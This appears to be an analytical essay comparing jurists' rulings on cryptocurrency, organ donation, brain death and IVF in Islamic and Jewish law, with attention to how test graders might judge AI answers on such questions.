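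Al-Mansouri objects that the Palestinian council cited no Qur'anic verse or hadith for its conditions, and that something can be property without being money. His second point seems right, since a horse is property but not money. On the first, classical law offers some support to both sides. Hanafi jurists treated copper coins as money because people agreed to use them that way, and held that the coins lost this status when people stopped. This supports a test of public acceptance, but gives less support to a requirement that the state issue the money.

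Two Indonesian bodies have judged bitcoin differently depending on its role. MUI prohibited cryptocurrency as a currency but did not rule it out as a commodity, and Pratiwi reports that the religious affairs ministry still referred to this fatwa in October 2026. Weeks earlier, *Muktamar Ke-35 NU Nyatakan Bitcoin Sah sebagai Aset dan Alat Transaksi* (Yuliastuti, 2026) reported a ruling by the congress of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, whose scholars mostly follow the Shafi'i school. The congress accepted bitcoin as a digital asset and a means of transaction, but not as a currency. It reasoned that bitcoin has value and use, that owners can exchange and transfer it, and that a private key protects it.

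Both bodies therefore deny that bitcoin is a currency. It is less clear whether they disagree about buying a laptop with bitcoin. MUI prohibits the payment if it counts as using a currency, but might allow it on the same conditions as other trade in commodities if it counts as bartering one asset for another.

### Price swings, gharar and gambling

The textbook case of gharar is the sale of fish still in the sea. The buyer doesn't know how many fish he will get, if any. Someone who buys a tenth of a bitcoin knows exactly what he will get, but not what it will be worth next month. Al-Mansouri argues that gharar concerns the attributes of the thing sold, not its future price. Abu-Bakar points out that the prices of other lawful goods also rise and fall. If volatility alone were gharar, buying gold or wheat in an unstable market could be unlawful too.

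Besides price, the Palestinian council cited hacking, sudden changes in regulation and the lack of anyone who guarantees the coin. The Syrian Islamic Council added that a technical failure could destroy a purely digital asset, and that traders have no reference point for valuing it. Some of these dangers could deprive the owner of control of the coin altogether, so they are closer to the example of the fish in the sea than a falling price is. But people also lose cash and jewellery to thieves, so a jurist still has to decide how likely a loss must be to count as gharar.

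Egypt's Dar al-Ifta argued by analogy, comparing bitcoin to counterfeit money and to the dust from a goldsmith's floor, which jurists barred people from selling because the buyer cannot know how much gold is in it. Al-Mansouri rejects the comparison. First, he objects that the fatwa doesn't show an illa (the feature that makes a ruling apply) taken from a primary text. Second, he argues that Bitcoin is more transparent than a bag of dust because anyone can inspect its public ledger. Many jurists would find the first objection too strict, since they regularly extend rulings from their school's own precedents. The second is stronger because the ledger does show how many coins an address holds, though not who owns the address or why anyone should value the coins.

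The gambling argument has two versions. The first concerns traders who bet on the price. Mohd Daud Bakar, a Malaysian scholar whom Al-Mansouri cites approvingly, answers that bitcoin's risks are comparable to those of other permitted investments. The second concerns mining, in which miners' computers race to add the next batch of transactions to the ledger and the winner receives new coins. The Palestinian council likened this race to gambling. Al-Mansouri calls the comparison inaccurate because miners do useful work securing the network and do not take one another's stakes.

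His account of the facts is mostly right. Chance does decide who wins each round, and the losers have spent electricity and receive nothing for that round. But he leaves out that a miner with more computing power wins more often, a fact that helps his opponents. Better technical knowledge would improve the argument, but jurists would still have to decide whether an uncertain reward for useful work is a wager or more like a prize for finding a lost camel, which many jurists allow.

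### Public harm and the missing state

Some jurists prohibit cryptocurrency because of what people might do with it, or what could happen to an economy that adopts it. The Palestinian and Syrian councils both cited money laundering. The Palestinian council also cited drug trafficking and a warning from the Palestinian Monetary Authority that money exchanged for bitcoin could become worthless. These arguments resemble blocking the means, which Shafi'is mostly reject, so the same evidence of crime should carry different weight in different schools.

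Criminals also use cash, but jurists don't prohibit cash for that reason. A jurist who prohibits cryptocurrency on these grounds therefore has to argue that it leads to harm much more often than cash does, or that authorities cannot control the harm. Al-Mansouri thinks the prohibiting muftis have confused what bitcoin is with how some people use it. Jurists who block the means would reply that this doctrine is meant to prohibit acts that are lawful in themselves because of the harm they lead to.

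State backing also matters because, according to Allam, only the state may issue currency, so private issuance interferes with the ruler's authority. Al-Mansouri replies that classical jurists were discussing metal coins when they wrote about the ruler's right to issue currency, and that Allam assumed a consensus without proving it. If the old rule existed to prevent debased coins, the analogy from minting to digital money is weak, because bitcoin contains no metal to debase. The analogy is stronger if the rule was meant to keep the ruler in control of the money supply.

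The Syrian council and al-Qaradaghi based their prohibitions on facts that a government could change. The Syrian scholars would lift theirs if a central bank or other reliable authority set prices and prevented manipulation, and if traders avoided usury and other prohibited dealings. In a short video fatwa, al-Qaradaghi classified cryptocurrency as an algorithm and not a property claim. Yet he prohibited investing in it only because it could lead to harm, in order to protect people's property, and he urged Islamic countries to issue their own cryptocurrencies. The Karachi muftis also denied that a coin is wealth, but they ruled much more harshly on purchases already made.

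An Egyptian prohibition and a Malaysian permission may therefore conflict less than they seem. If regulation can reduce uncertainty enough to make a coin lawful, a jurist could prohibit trade on an unsupervised exchange and permit it on a licensed one without changing his view of the law. Allam's claim about the state's monopoly is harder to reconcile with this reading, unless the state gives permission.

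### Why the academy did not rule

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy considered these questions in Dubai in November 2019, two months after holding a specialist symposium in Jeddah. Its Resolution No. 237 (8/24) begins by distinguishing bitcoin from alternative coins such as ethereum and from tokens that people can exchange for goods and other assets. It also notes that users can remain pseudonymous, that some countries require trading platforms to obtain a licence, and that many studies warn of unstable prices.

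The International Islamic Fiqh Academy gives no ruling under the heading "Shariah Ruling" but lists two issues that need further study. One is whether a cryptocurrency is a commodity, a benefit, a financial investment or a digital asset. The other is whether Islamic law recognises it as property with real value that people may trade. The academy then mentions the significant risks and recommends more research.

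The academy had thus stopped at the first two choices. The four options in its first question do not include money, although the resolution is titled "Electronic Currencies". If "benefit" here means the use of a thing, that option would matter especially to Hanafis, who traditionally hold that the use of a thing is not wealth. The members knew about the volatility but did not treat it as enough to justify a prohibition.

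Al-Mansouri wrote in 2025 that the academy was still studying the matter, and compared its caution to its situation over paper money in 1986. The subject came up again at the Putrajaya session in December 2026. Young Journalists Club reports that the papers there distinguished central banks' digital currencies from decentralised cryptocurrencies and other digital assets, and that many called for legal supervision and protection of people's property. Sada El-Balad's report on the closing session mentions a declaration and two political statements but no ruling on cryptocurrency. Resolution 237 appears to remain the academy's last known position.

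### Counting the fatwas

Asif and Sultan (2025), in *A Thematic Analysis of Fatwas on Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency*, collected 32 public fatwas issued from 2014 to 2024 by 20 authorities in 12 jurisdictions. They searched fatwa sites and research databases, followed references, and coded the texts for recurring reasons. A second researcher checked about a quarter of the coded material, and the two researchers agreed on over 90 percent of it after discussion.

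| Verdict | Fatwas | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 17 | 53% |
| Permitted under conditions or regulation | 10 | 31% |
| Neutral pending further evidence | 5 | 16% |

Gambling came up in 26 of the 32 fatwas. Some muftis discussed the comparison to distinguish speculation from other uses, so the count doesn't show how many considered cryptocurrency to be gambling.

The counts are uncertain. Asif and Sultan list the academy's 2019 resolution as a prohibition, although the academy postponed its decision. Moving it to the neutral group would reduce the prohibitions to 16 of the 32 fatwas, or half. They also list a 2021 prohibition by Diyanet, while Al-Mansouri quotes Diyanet's coin-by-coin ruling of 2017. Readers cannot recount the fatwas because the published list names issuing bodies but not all 32 fatwas. The article also ends with a stray line like those chatbots add to their answers,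 which raises doubts about how carefully anyone checked the text.

The sample was not representative, because it included only fatwas available in Arabic or English. Each fatwa also counted equally, whether it came from a lone scholar or a national council. The figures show that published opinion is divided, but a test maker could not use the majority of 17 as the position of any school.

Asif and Sultan attribute the opposite rulings mainly to differences in method. Some jurists ask what a coin consists of and who backs it, while others ask whether people accept and use it. They also see a gradual shift from prohibition towards conditional acceptance by 2023 as regulation improved. The Indonesian congress's 2026 ruling fits that trend, but the Karachi ruling of the same year does not.

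Al-Mansouri instead chose influential prohibitions and compared their reasoning with the standards of Islamic legal theory, using a few permissive rulings for context. This lets him examine each argument closely and identify errors, but his selection cannot show how common those errors are. He also praises the permissive rulings but examines them less closely than the prohibitions.

### Disagreement about law, facts and objects

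Two muftis disagree about law if they would still rule differently after accepting the same facts. Suppose both accept that millions of people trade bitcoin, that no state backs it and that its price may halve in a year. One may hold that custom is enough to make bitcoin wealth, while the other requires an underlying asset or right, and more research into the technology would not settle their disagreement.

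Factual disagreements are different, because evidence could in principle remove them. The Karachi muftis based their ruling on the research and opinion of experts "so far", which implies that different expert findings could change it. Many of the arguments mix the two kinds:

| Point in dispute | Kind of disagreement | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Does an issuer hold the reserves it claims? | Fact | An audit |
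| Does criminal use outweigh lawful use? | Fact | Data on transactions |
| How much criminal use justifies a prohibition? | Law | Agreement on when to block a means |
| Is mining a wager? | Both | An accurate account of mining, then agreement on what counts as a wager |
| Does public acceptance make a coin wealth? | Law | Agreement on the definition of wealth |

Some rulings only seem to conflict because they address different tokens or different uses of the same token. A prohibition on bitcoin as a currency doesn't contradict a permission to hold it as an asset, and a ruling on bitcoin may not apply to a token that gives its owner a claim on gold. The Karachi fatwa covers "USDT or other crypto tokens" together. USDT is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for about one US dollar, whereas nobody promises to redeem a bitcoin.

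NDTV's *Trading Is Haram* reports that Bilal bin Saqib, chairman of Pakistan's virtual assets regulator, objected to this grouping and asked the seminary to assess digital assets by category. He argued that fully reserved stablecoins and gold-backed tokens carry an enforceable claim on something tangible, and that an Islamic bond recorded on a blockchain represents ownership of an asset that earns income. He conceded that the scholars' concerns about purely speculative tokens deserved serious attention. Saqib has an interest in the answer because his agency promotes a licensed market, but his distinction bears directly on the seminary's reason for its ruling. The muftis could accept his description of stablecoins and permit payment in USDT while still prohibiting payment in bitcoin, without changing their definition of wealth.

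## Where do scholars divide on organ donation, brain death and IVF?

Jurists' disagreements about organ donation concern what people may do with a human body and when a person is dead, whereas their disagreements about bitcoin often concern what a coin is. The definition of death matters most for heart donation, because removing a living donor's heart kills the donor.

### Inviolability and saving life

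Neither the Qur'an nor the hadith mentions transplants, so both sides argue from more general texts and from old cases. In 1967 Muhammad Shafi Usmani, the grand mufti of Pakistan, prohibited taking organs from the dead. (He was a Hanafi of the Deobandi movement, and his name is unrelated to the Shafi'i school.) *Beyond Mufti Shafi's Fatwa* (Maravia, 2026) lists his reasons: removing an organ mutilates a body that God created, it delays a burial that should be quick, and it could encourage trafficking, as a scandal over the bone trade in Calcutta had suggested.

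Hanafi precedent gives him some support. The school's manuals bar the use of human hair, teeth and bone, and they forbid eating human flesh even to avoid starving to death. By the same reasoning, kidney failure arguably doesn't justify using a corpse either.

Scholars who permit donation start from the value of saving life. The Qur'an lets a starving person eat carrion and compares saving one life to saving all mankind. The verse on carrion supports receiving an organ better than giving one, since it excuses only the person in need. Supporters reply that if a patient may save himself this way, others have a collective duty to make it possible.

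Mohammed Zubair Butt, a Bradford mufti who also trained in the Deobandi tradition, answers the prohibitions one by one in *Organ Donation and Transplantation in Islam*. He completed it in 2019, after the National Health Service's transplant agency asked him for an updated fatwa.

| Argument against donation | Butt's answer |
|---|---|
| It violates human dignity | The sources don't define dignity precisely, so it depends partly on custom, and people now see donation as a gift |
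| A hadith forbids breaking a dead person's bones | The hadith concerned deliberate disrespect |
| It is mutilation | Mutilation involves an intent to punish |
| People do not own their bodies | A person may still make decisions about his body unless they conflict with God's right, which Butt understands as the public interest |
| It leads to trafficking | Hanafis do not treat blocking the means as a principle in its own right, and British regulation makes trafficking very unlikely |

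Butt's best precedent is probably the case of a pregnant woman who dies while her child is still alive. Most jurists, including Hanafis, allow her body to be cut open to save the child, so they accept that saving a life can matter more than keeping a corpse intact. An opponent could reply that this operation removes the child, whereas a transplant removes part of the body itself.

Butt also cites jurists who let a starving person eat human flesh, but they are mostly Shafi'is and Hanbalis, so a strict Hanafi grader would have to discount that precedent. In its brief, the transplant agency asked him to draw on all four Sunni schools, although an acknowledgement in the same document describes the result as a Hanafi perspective.

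### The academy's resolution and Butt's opinion

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy had already permitted donation after death in *A Human receiving the Organs of another Human, Dead or Alive* (1988). The organ must keep the recipient alive or restore a primary function such as sight, and nobody may sell it. According to Butt, the resolution passed by majority, and the record does not show how the academy satisfied those who disagreed.

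Butt reaches the same general verdict but differs from the academy on important details:

| | Mufti Shafi, 1967 | International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 1988 | Butt, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May surgeons take organs from the dead? | No | Yes, under conditions | Yes, under conditions |
| Who can consent? | Nobody | The donor before death, the heirs afterwards, or the authorities if there are no heirs or nobody can identify the body | Only the donor |
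| Is a brain-dead person a possible donor? | No | Yes | No |

Butt argues that heirs cannot consent to organ donation on a dead man's behalf, because a right over one's own body is not property they can inherit. But he accepts the man's own silence as consent in a country with an opt-out law, provided the public knows about the law.

The 1988 resolution is less clear about living donors. It allows them to give parts that grow back, such as blood and skin, and forbids them to give a vital organ such as the heart. A healthy donor's kidney fits neither description. The resolution mentions kidneys when it classifies organs, but leaves every case it hasn't ruled on for further study. A test maker who cites it as permission for living kidney donation goes beyond its text. Butt allows living donation subject to conditions.

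### Disagreement among South Asian Hanafis

Mufti Shafi's prohibition became the dominant Deobandi position, but not all Deobandi scholars followed it. His son Taqi Usmani, who signed the Karachi ruling on cryptocurrency, has suspended judgment on transplants. Ali (2021) reports in *Organ-ised Rejection* that Usmani still allows a patient in dire need to accept an organ.

Butt's 2022 chapter, also called *Organ Donation and Transplantation in Islam*, describes the stock answer that the fatwa department of Usmani's seminary gave to the question. The department told patients with organ failure that authorities differed and that they could follow any established opinion. Butt learned this answer as a trainee and relied on it for about 22 years, though its brevity frustrated him. A grader who used it as the reference answer would have to fail both a plain "permitted" and a plain "prohibited".

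The Islamic Fiqh Academy of India allows Muslims to receive organs from living or dead donors, but to donate their own only while alive.

Wifaqul Ulama, a British body of Muslim scholars, issued a statement against opt-out organ donation in 2020, shortly before England adopted it. Maravia reports that 53 signatories approved the body's fatwa, which supports the older prohibition. South Asian Hanafis who share much of their training have variously prohibited donation, permitted it, limited it to living donors or declined to rule, and none of these is plainly the position of the Hanafi school.

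### Why brain death decides who can give a heart

A severe brain injury can permanently stop a person from breathing. A ventilator can then supply oxygen and the heart may keep beating, because it generates its own rhythm. Doctors may declare such a patient dead while his chest still rises and his skin is warm. Padela and Rashid (2023), in *Islamic Perspectives on Brain Death*, observe that this confuses families because the traditional signs of life seem to be present.

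The medical criterion for brain death varies between countries. The American definition that Rosner and Tendler quote in *Definition of Death in Judaism* requires the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. The British criterion is the irreversible loss of the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe, which doctors diagnose by testing the brain stem.

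Organs deteriorate quickly without oxygen, so brain-dead patients are especially valuable as donors. They provide most deceased-donor organs in the United States, according to the President's Council on Bioethics in *Controversies in the Determination of Death*. A surgeon may take a beating heart to save someone else if these patients are dead, but he commits homicide if they are alive, as Navon explains for Jewish law in *Organ Transplants*.

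Surgeons can now transplant some hearts that have stopped beating, but they have to act quickly. British doctors wait five minutes after the circulation stops before they declare death. By then the heart will not restart by itself, but Butt objects that doctors might still be able to restart it, so they cannot be sure that the soul has left the body. He allows surgeons to take organs only once resuscitation is impossible, when little except corneas and other tissue is still usable.

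Butt's opinion is therefore more restrictive than its general verdict suggests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ donation and your beliefs* expresses hope that the opinion will lead more Muslims to register as donors. A Muslim who registers because of the opinion may not realise that it rules out most donations of hearts, lungs and livers. An AI answer that reports only "Butt permits organ donation" would be accurate but could badly mislead someone who wants to donate his heart after death.

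### Two Muslim councils and one ventilator

In October 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled in *Life-Support Equipment* that a person is legally dead when breathing and heartbeat have stopped irreversibly. A person is also legally dead when all brain activity has stopped irreversibly and, in Butt's account of the ruling, the brain has begun to decompose. Doctors may then remove the ventilator even if the heart is still beating.

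A year later the Muslim World League's academy in Mecca also allowed doctors to turn off the ventilator of a brain-dead patient, but held that the patient does not die until his breathing and heartbeat stop.

Suppose a man is brain-dead on a ventilator when his father dies. Under the 1986 resolution, the son died before his father and inherits nothing from him. Under the Mecca ruling, the son was still alive, so he inherits a share, which passes to his own heirs when his heart stops. The two councils would also give a surgeon opposite answers about taking the son's heart. A test question only about whether doctors may turn off the ventilator would miss this disagreement about death, because the councils agree on that point.

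Both councils accept that death is the departure of the soul, which no instrument can detect. The Syrian jurist Muhammad Said Ramadan al-Buti applied *istishab*, the presumption of continuity. He argued that the patient was certainly alive before and a beating heart leaves his death in doubt, so jurists should presume that he is still alive. Supporters of the brain criterion often cite Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century Hanbali who held that the soul gives the body sensation and voluntary movement and leaves when the organs can no longer respond to it. They identify this loss of response with the death of the brain.

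Al-Buti's presumption cannot settle the dispute alone, because it applies only while there is reasonable doubt, and someone who accepts the brain criterion thinks the tests have removed that doubt. Ibn al-Qayyim's description doesn't settle it either, because he knew nothing of ventilators and did not say which organ's failure would be decisive.

Butt notes that the doctors at the 1986 meeting unanimously supported brain-stem death, yet the resolution requires all brain function to have stopped. A British patient whose doctors have tested only the brain stem may therefore be dead in English law but not under the resolution. The resolution also requires decomposition, which makes such a patient even less likely to meet its definition. Better medical knowledge would help a grader recognize that a council's acceptance of "brain death" may not cover every hospital's version of it.

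### Breath and heartbeat in Jewish law

The Talmud describes rescuers who dig through a collapsed building on the Sabbath and check whether a buried person is breathing. Some poskim (authorities on Jewish law) infer that breathing marks the difference between life and death. Others think that breath is only a sign of a beating heart, so its absence doesn't prove death if doctors can detect a heartbeat. Before ventilators, the two readings nearly always led to the same answer.

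In 1986 Israel's Chief Rabbinate accepted the first view, after a committee studied the medical facts and the legal sources. It concluded that a person is dead once breathing has stopped irreversibly and doctors can verify this objectively, even if the heart still beats. *Defining Death* (2013) similarly argues that Judaism has historically defined life and death by respiration.

The Rabbinical Council of America, an association of Modern Orthodox rabbis, had a less settled position. Angel recalls in *Brain-Stem Death and Organ Donation* that, as the council's president from 1990 to 1992, he asked Rabbi Moshe Tendler to prepare a form on which Jews could appoint someone to make medical decisions for them. Tendler concluded that brain-stem death is death in Jewish law. In 2010 a committee of seven rabbis sent the council's members a 110-page study that raised doubts about his conclusion. Ain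 (2010) reports in *RCA backs off stand on brain death for transplants* that most of the authorities cited in the study defined death by the loss of breathing and heartbeat.

The Jerusalem Post's *US rabbis avoid clear stance on brain-stem death* described the study as a reversal of long-standing policy. But in January 2011 the Rabbinical Council of America stated that it had no official position and that the study was only an informational guide. Its *RCA Clarifies Its Stance Regarding Brain Stem Death and Jewish Law* (2011) listed eminent rabbis on both sides, including Tendler and the Chief Rabbinate, who accepted brain-stem death as death, and J. David Bleich and Hershel Schachter, who did not. It left each rabbi to decide for himself.

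The dispute also affects patients who need organs. Prager, the chair of a medical ethics committee at Columbia University, said in The Forward's *Orthodox Rabbinic Group Seeks To Clarify Stance on Organ Donation* that Jews may reject brain death. But he found it "morally repugnant" for those who do to accept an organ from a donor they think surgeons murdered. A rabbi could reply that the patient didn't cause the donor's death, though this is harder to argue if surgeons remove the organ because the patient is on a waiting list.

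The council reported much wider agreement on donation itself. Almost all authorities consider it a *mitzva*, a religious duty, when Jewish law permits the procedure and it saves a life. Living kidney donation is permitted and praiseworthy, and most authorities encourage people to donate corneas after death because they consider saving sight similar to saving a life.

### IVF and lineage

Even jurists who permit most transplants usually exclude testicles and ovaries. Butt reasons that these organs still carry the donor's genetic traits after the transplant, so a child conceived later would descend from the donor. IVF raises the same concern because doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a womb, so the woman who provides the egg, the woman who gives birth and the man who provides the sperm need not belong to one marriage.

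Most Sunni bodies permit IVF only when a husband provides the sperm, his wife provides the egg and carries the child, and they are still married. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy adopted this position in 1986. The Muslim World League's academy briefly allowed a second wife of the same husband to carry the embryo, then withdrew the permission.

Most Sunni jurists object to sperm donation mainly because of lineage (*nasab*), which determines whom a person inherits from and whom he may not marry. In Sunni law a child's paternal lineage normally depends on his parents' marriage. A sperm donor is not married to the mother, and her husband did not father the child. If the donor is anonymous, the child could also unknowingly marry a half-sister. A public register of donors would remove that danger, but most Sunni jurists would still object because the donor would not be married to the mother.

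Twelver Shia authorities disagree about donor eggs and sperm. Ali Khamenei, who became Iran's supreme leader in 1989, permitted both if the procedure involved no unlawful touching or looking. He held that the child's lineage follows the egg and sperm providers, so the child does not inherit from an infertile husband who raises him. Ali al-Sistani, the most widely followed Shia authority in Iraq, prohibited fertilisation with another man's sperm. By most accounts he was more lenient about donor eggs but advised caution about which woman is the mother.

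The dispute over donor sperm is partly about why adultery is wrong. If adultery is wrong because it confuses lineages, using donor sperm resembles it even though nobody has had intercourse, but if the prohibition concerns the sexual act, it doesn't cover a laboratory procedure. The Twelver school's rejection of such analogies helps explain why Khamenei permits donor sperm, but not why Sistani, who belongs to the same school, prohibits it.

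A Twelver who isn't a jurist normally follows one senior scholar. If a Twelver couple ask an AI system whether they may use donor sperm, the right answer depends on which scholar they follow, so a test question on this needs to name the scholar as well as the school.

### Two possible mothers

Jewish status passes through the mother. If a Jewish woman carries a child conceived from a non-Jewish woman's egg, poskim (rabbis who rule on Jewish law) must decide which woman is the mother before they can say whether the child is Jewish by birth. The answer also affects which relatives the child may marry.

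One argument that the woman who gives birth is the legal mother, rather than the egg donor, comes from a Talmudic discussion of a woman who converts to Judaism while pregnant with twins. The twins count as brothers through their mother. Converts lose their earlier family ties in Jewish law, so the tie between the twins apparently arises at birth. But this woman also conceived the twins, so the case doesn't separate providing the egg from giving birth. The rabbis of the Talmud did not know about the human egg, which scientists first observed in the nineteenth century.

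Some scholars argue that the woman who provides the egg is the child's mother under Jewish law, because a man becomes a father by providing sperm although he never carries the child. Opponents reply that the law need not treat the two parents alike, since only a woman can be pregnant.

Some poskim treat both women as possible mothers and apply the stricter rule in each case. They may forbid the child to marry close relatives of either woman, and if one of the women isn't Jewish, they may tell the parents to have the child converted. Conversion removes the doubt about whether the child is Jewish without settling who the mother is, so two poskim can give a family the same advice while disagreeing about motherhood.

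### What scholars told interviewers

Between mid-December 2021 and early 2022, Maravia interviewed 30 people about the health service's material on organ donation. Eighteen were religious scholars (including imams and chaplains), ten were health professionals, and two were community members with personal experience of kidney donation.

| | Participants who mentioned him | Share of all 30 |
|---|---|---|
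| Mufti Shafi | 8 | 27% |
| Butt | 12 | 40% |

Participants described Butt's work as a "game changer" and "well researched", and all three hospital chaplains endorsed it. Participants did not criticise Mufti Shafi directly, but some criticised scholars who apply his ruling in Britain without considering current medical practice.

The figures cannot show what share of British imams permit donation, because they count how many people mentioned each scholar, not how many agreed with him. Some of Maravia's conclusions seem too strong. He describes the 12 participants who called Butt's opinion a "fatwa" as three quarters of the interviewees, but they are 40 percent of the 30. He also takes their use of the word as a sign of high regard, but Butt calls the document a fatwa in his acknowledgements, so they may simply have used his word.

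A smaller study suggests why a council's ruling may have little effect. *Three British muftis' understanding of organ transplantation* (Ali, 2019) supplements a review of fatwas with a few interviews. Maravia reports one mufti's view that Muslims from the Indian subcontinent would follow Taqi Usmani whatever an international academy said. The sample is far too small for percentages, but the remark is consistent with the disagreement among South Asian Hanafis.

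### What produced agreement

Better medical results have removed some objections. In the late 1960s Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority on Jewish law, and Israel's chief rabbi Yehudah Unterman called heart transplants a double murder, of the donor and of the recipient, according to Jacob and Zemer in *Death and euthanasia in Jewish law*. Many recipients died in the early years of transplant surgery, but as more survived, the charge of murdering the recipient lost its force. The charge of murdering the donor did not, because it depends on how death is defined.

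Council rulings had the most effect where governments and hospitals acted on them. Saudi surgeons began transplanting organs from brain-dead donors immediately after the academy's 1986 resolution and had transplanted more than 3,600 by the end of 2008, according to *Organ transplantation*, a review from a Sunni perspective. In 1988, Jordan's Iftaa' Board based its own resolution on the academy's, and it later reaffirmed that resolution.

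In Britain, permissive rulings had less influence. The Muslim Law (Shariah) Council accepted both organ donation and brain-stem death in 1995, but Butt points out that none of the 19 signatories represented the Deobandis, who run about 41 percent of British mosques. The European Council for Fatwa and Research endorsed the academy's position in 2000, but Butt thinks this council also has little influence among Deobandis and Barelwis, who together run about 65 percent of the mosques.

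Some apparent agreement is repetition. NHS Blood and Transplant's *An Islamic perspective on organ donation* counts more than 100 fatwas on the subject worldwide. Branden and Broeckaert (2022), in *The ongoing charity of organ donation*, studied English-language Sunni fatwas online and found that websites repost the same material, which makes the message more uniform. Ten copies of one fatwa show that website editors like it, but they don't show that ten muftis derived the same ruling.

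Practical need has led more scholars to give an opinion. *Re-examination of the fatawa on organ donation* (2019) reports that several British Muslim scholars declared donation permissible and even meritorious after Wales introduced its opt-out law in 2015. Butt wrote his opinion because a similar change was coming in England and he felt he couldn't delay any longer. The opt-out law also prompted opposition from Wifaqul Ulama, so it did not determine the scholars' answer.

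In April 2025, a group of Pakistani scholars and doctors declared organ donation after death permissible at a meeting in Karachi, where Mufti Shafi's ruling had long been influential. Arab News' *Pakistani religious scholars say Islam permits organ donation after death* (2025) mentions the country's severe shortage of organs. The chairman of Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology, a state advisory body, allowed donation after doctors confirm brain death if the donor consented beforehand or the family approves. Butt rejects both brain death and family consent. One speaker at the Karachi meeting called for distinguishing between clinical and Islamic definitions of death, according to The News International's *Ulema, including CII chairman, declare organ donation after death permissible under Islam*.

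## Does a school's method determine the answer to a new question?

A school's method is determinate on a question if every competent jurist who applies it faithfully reaches the same verdict. The Hanafi method is determinate on a widow's share of her husband's estate. It is less clear whether the method is determinate on cryptocurrency, because two seminaries that teach largely the same Hanafi books disagree about whether a coin counts as wealth. One of them may have made a mistake, or the method may allow both answers.

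If a school's method allows only one answer to a new question, a grader can derive that answer and use it as the reference answer, even if no mufti has ruled on the question. If the method allows several answers, the grader may derive one and fail an AI system for giving another.

Whether a method is determinate is separate from whether a right answer exists and whether anyone can know it. If several people estimate the number of lentils in a sealed jar, a right answer exists and they could learn it by opening the jar and counting, but even careful estimators will reach different numbers. If the jar sinks in the sea, the right answer still exists but nobody can learn it. A method can also be determinate when no right answer exists. If a chess club gives the white pieces to the player whose name comes first alphabetically, everyone who applies the rule agrees on who plays white, but there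 is no fact beyond the rule about who should.

The definition depends heavily on the word "competent". A jurist who calls every colleague who disagrees with him incompetent can count any method as determinate. Al-Wansharisi came close to this when he treated the demolition of the Tamantit synagogue as beyond doubt, although five of the eight Maliki jurists had opposed it. A grader therefore needs a test of competence that doesn't depend on the verdict, such as a jurist's training or his record on settled questions. Competent jurists still make mistakes sometimes, so one disagreement doesn't prove that a method is indeterminate. Agreement doesn't prove that a method is determinate either, because the jurists may all have learned the answer from one teacher.

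### Eight paths to a verdict

Suppose a Hanafi mufti has to decide whether a Muslim may buy a book with a new digital coin. He must determine whether the coin is wealth, whether its uncertainty is tolerable, and whether its harm to the public is too small to justify a prohibition. His school's method allows him to answer yes or no to each question, and the purchase is lawful only if he answers yes to all three. The method therefore allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of answers, of which one permits the purchase and seven prohibit it.

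| Is the coin wealth? | Is its uncertainty tolerable? | Is the public harm too small to matter? | Number of paths | Verdict on the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Lawful |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Unlawful, though the sale is probably valid |
| Yes | No | Either | 2 | Unlawful, and the sale is defective |
| No | Either | Either | 4 | Unlawful, and the sale is void |

(In the second row, the objection concerns something outside the sale itself. Hanafis treat a sale made during the call to Friday prayer in a similar way: the parties sin, but the buyer owns the goods.)

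The eight paths need not be equally likely, so seven of them ending in prohibition doesn't imply an 87.5 percent chance that the coin is unlawful, or that a mufti will prohibit it. If nine muftis in ten answer yes to each question, and their answers to the three questions are independent, then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 percent of them will permit the purchase. The answers probably aren't independent, though. If 60 percent of muftis answer yes to every question and the rest answer no to every question, 60 percent will permit it. If 60 percent answer yes to each question but the answers are independent, only 22 percent will.

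The count also depends on how someone divides the choices. Splitting public harm into crime and the lack of state backing gives the mufti sixteen paths, fifteen of which prohibit the purchase, even though neither the coin nor the law has changed. A lawful sale has to pass every test, so each added test makes the prohibitions look more numerous.

The example shows that the method does not determine the answer to this question, provided that a Hanafi can accept either answer to each choice. Jurists may disagree about that too. Al-Mansouri argues that price swings are not gharar. If he is right and the coin has no other uncertainty, the second choice is unnecessary and four paths remain, one of which permits the purchase. The method can still determine the answer to a related question. If the seller of the coin takes people's money and never delivers anything, all eight paths prohibit the deal.

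### Is every qualified jurist correct?

Medieval Muslim jurists argued about whether qualified jurists who disagree on a question can all be correct. The *musawwiba* held that all of them are correct, and that no rule exists on such a question beyond their opinions. The *mukhatti'a* held that every legal question has one correct answer, and that jurists who miss it are mistaken but excused. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Ejtehād* calls these positions infallibilism and fallibilism.

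Jurists often compared the problem to that of travellers who have to pray towards Mecca but cannot see where it is. Each studies the stars or the wind and faces the direction he thinks most likely. A fallibilist points out that the Kaaba is in only one place, so at most one direction is right. An infallibilist replies that God required each traveller to face the direction he judged likely, and each has done so. Fallibilists also cited a hadith that promises a judge who makes an effort two rewards if he is right and one if he errs. The hadith seems to favour them, since it says that some judges err. Infallibilists could answer that the judge was wrong about a fact, such as who owned a camel.

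Infallibilism can give conflicting answers to two people who must act together. Suppose a husband and wife are both qualified jurists, and he says something in anger. She thinks his words ended the marriage, but he thinks they did not. If both are correct, she must leave and he may ask her to stay. Jurists who discussed such cases said the couple should go to a judge, whose ruling binds them both.

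Neither side accepted every opinion as correct. In *Al-Ghazālī on the Essentials of Interpretative Autonomy (Ijtihād)*, al-Ghazālī accepts a jurist's result as correct only if the jurist is qualified, the question lacks a decisive proof, and he has searched until he senses that nothing remains to be found. On this view, a jurist who denies the duty to pray five times a day has sinned, because that question isn't open. Al-Ghazālī also holds that theological questions have only one true answer. Later jurists treated legal and theological questions together. Mirza al-Qummi, a Twelver Shia jurist who died in 1816, also discussed how false beliefs affect a person's fate after death (Anchassi and Gleave 2024, *‘Is Every Mujtahid Correct?’ and the Implications of Holding Incorrect Theological Beliefs*).

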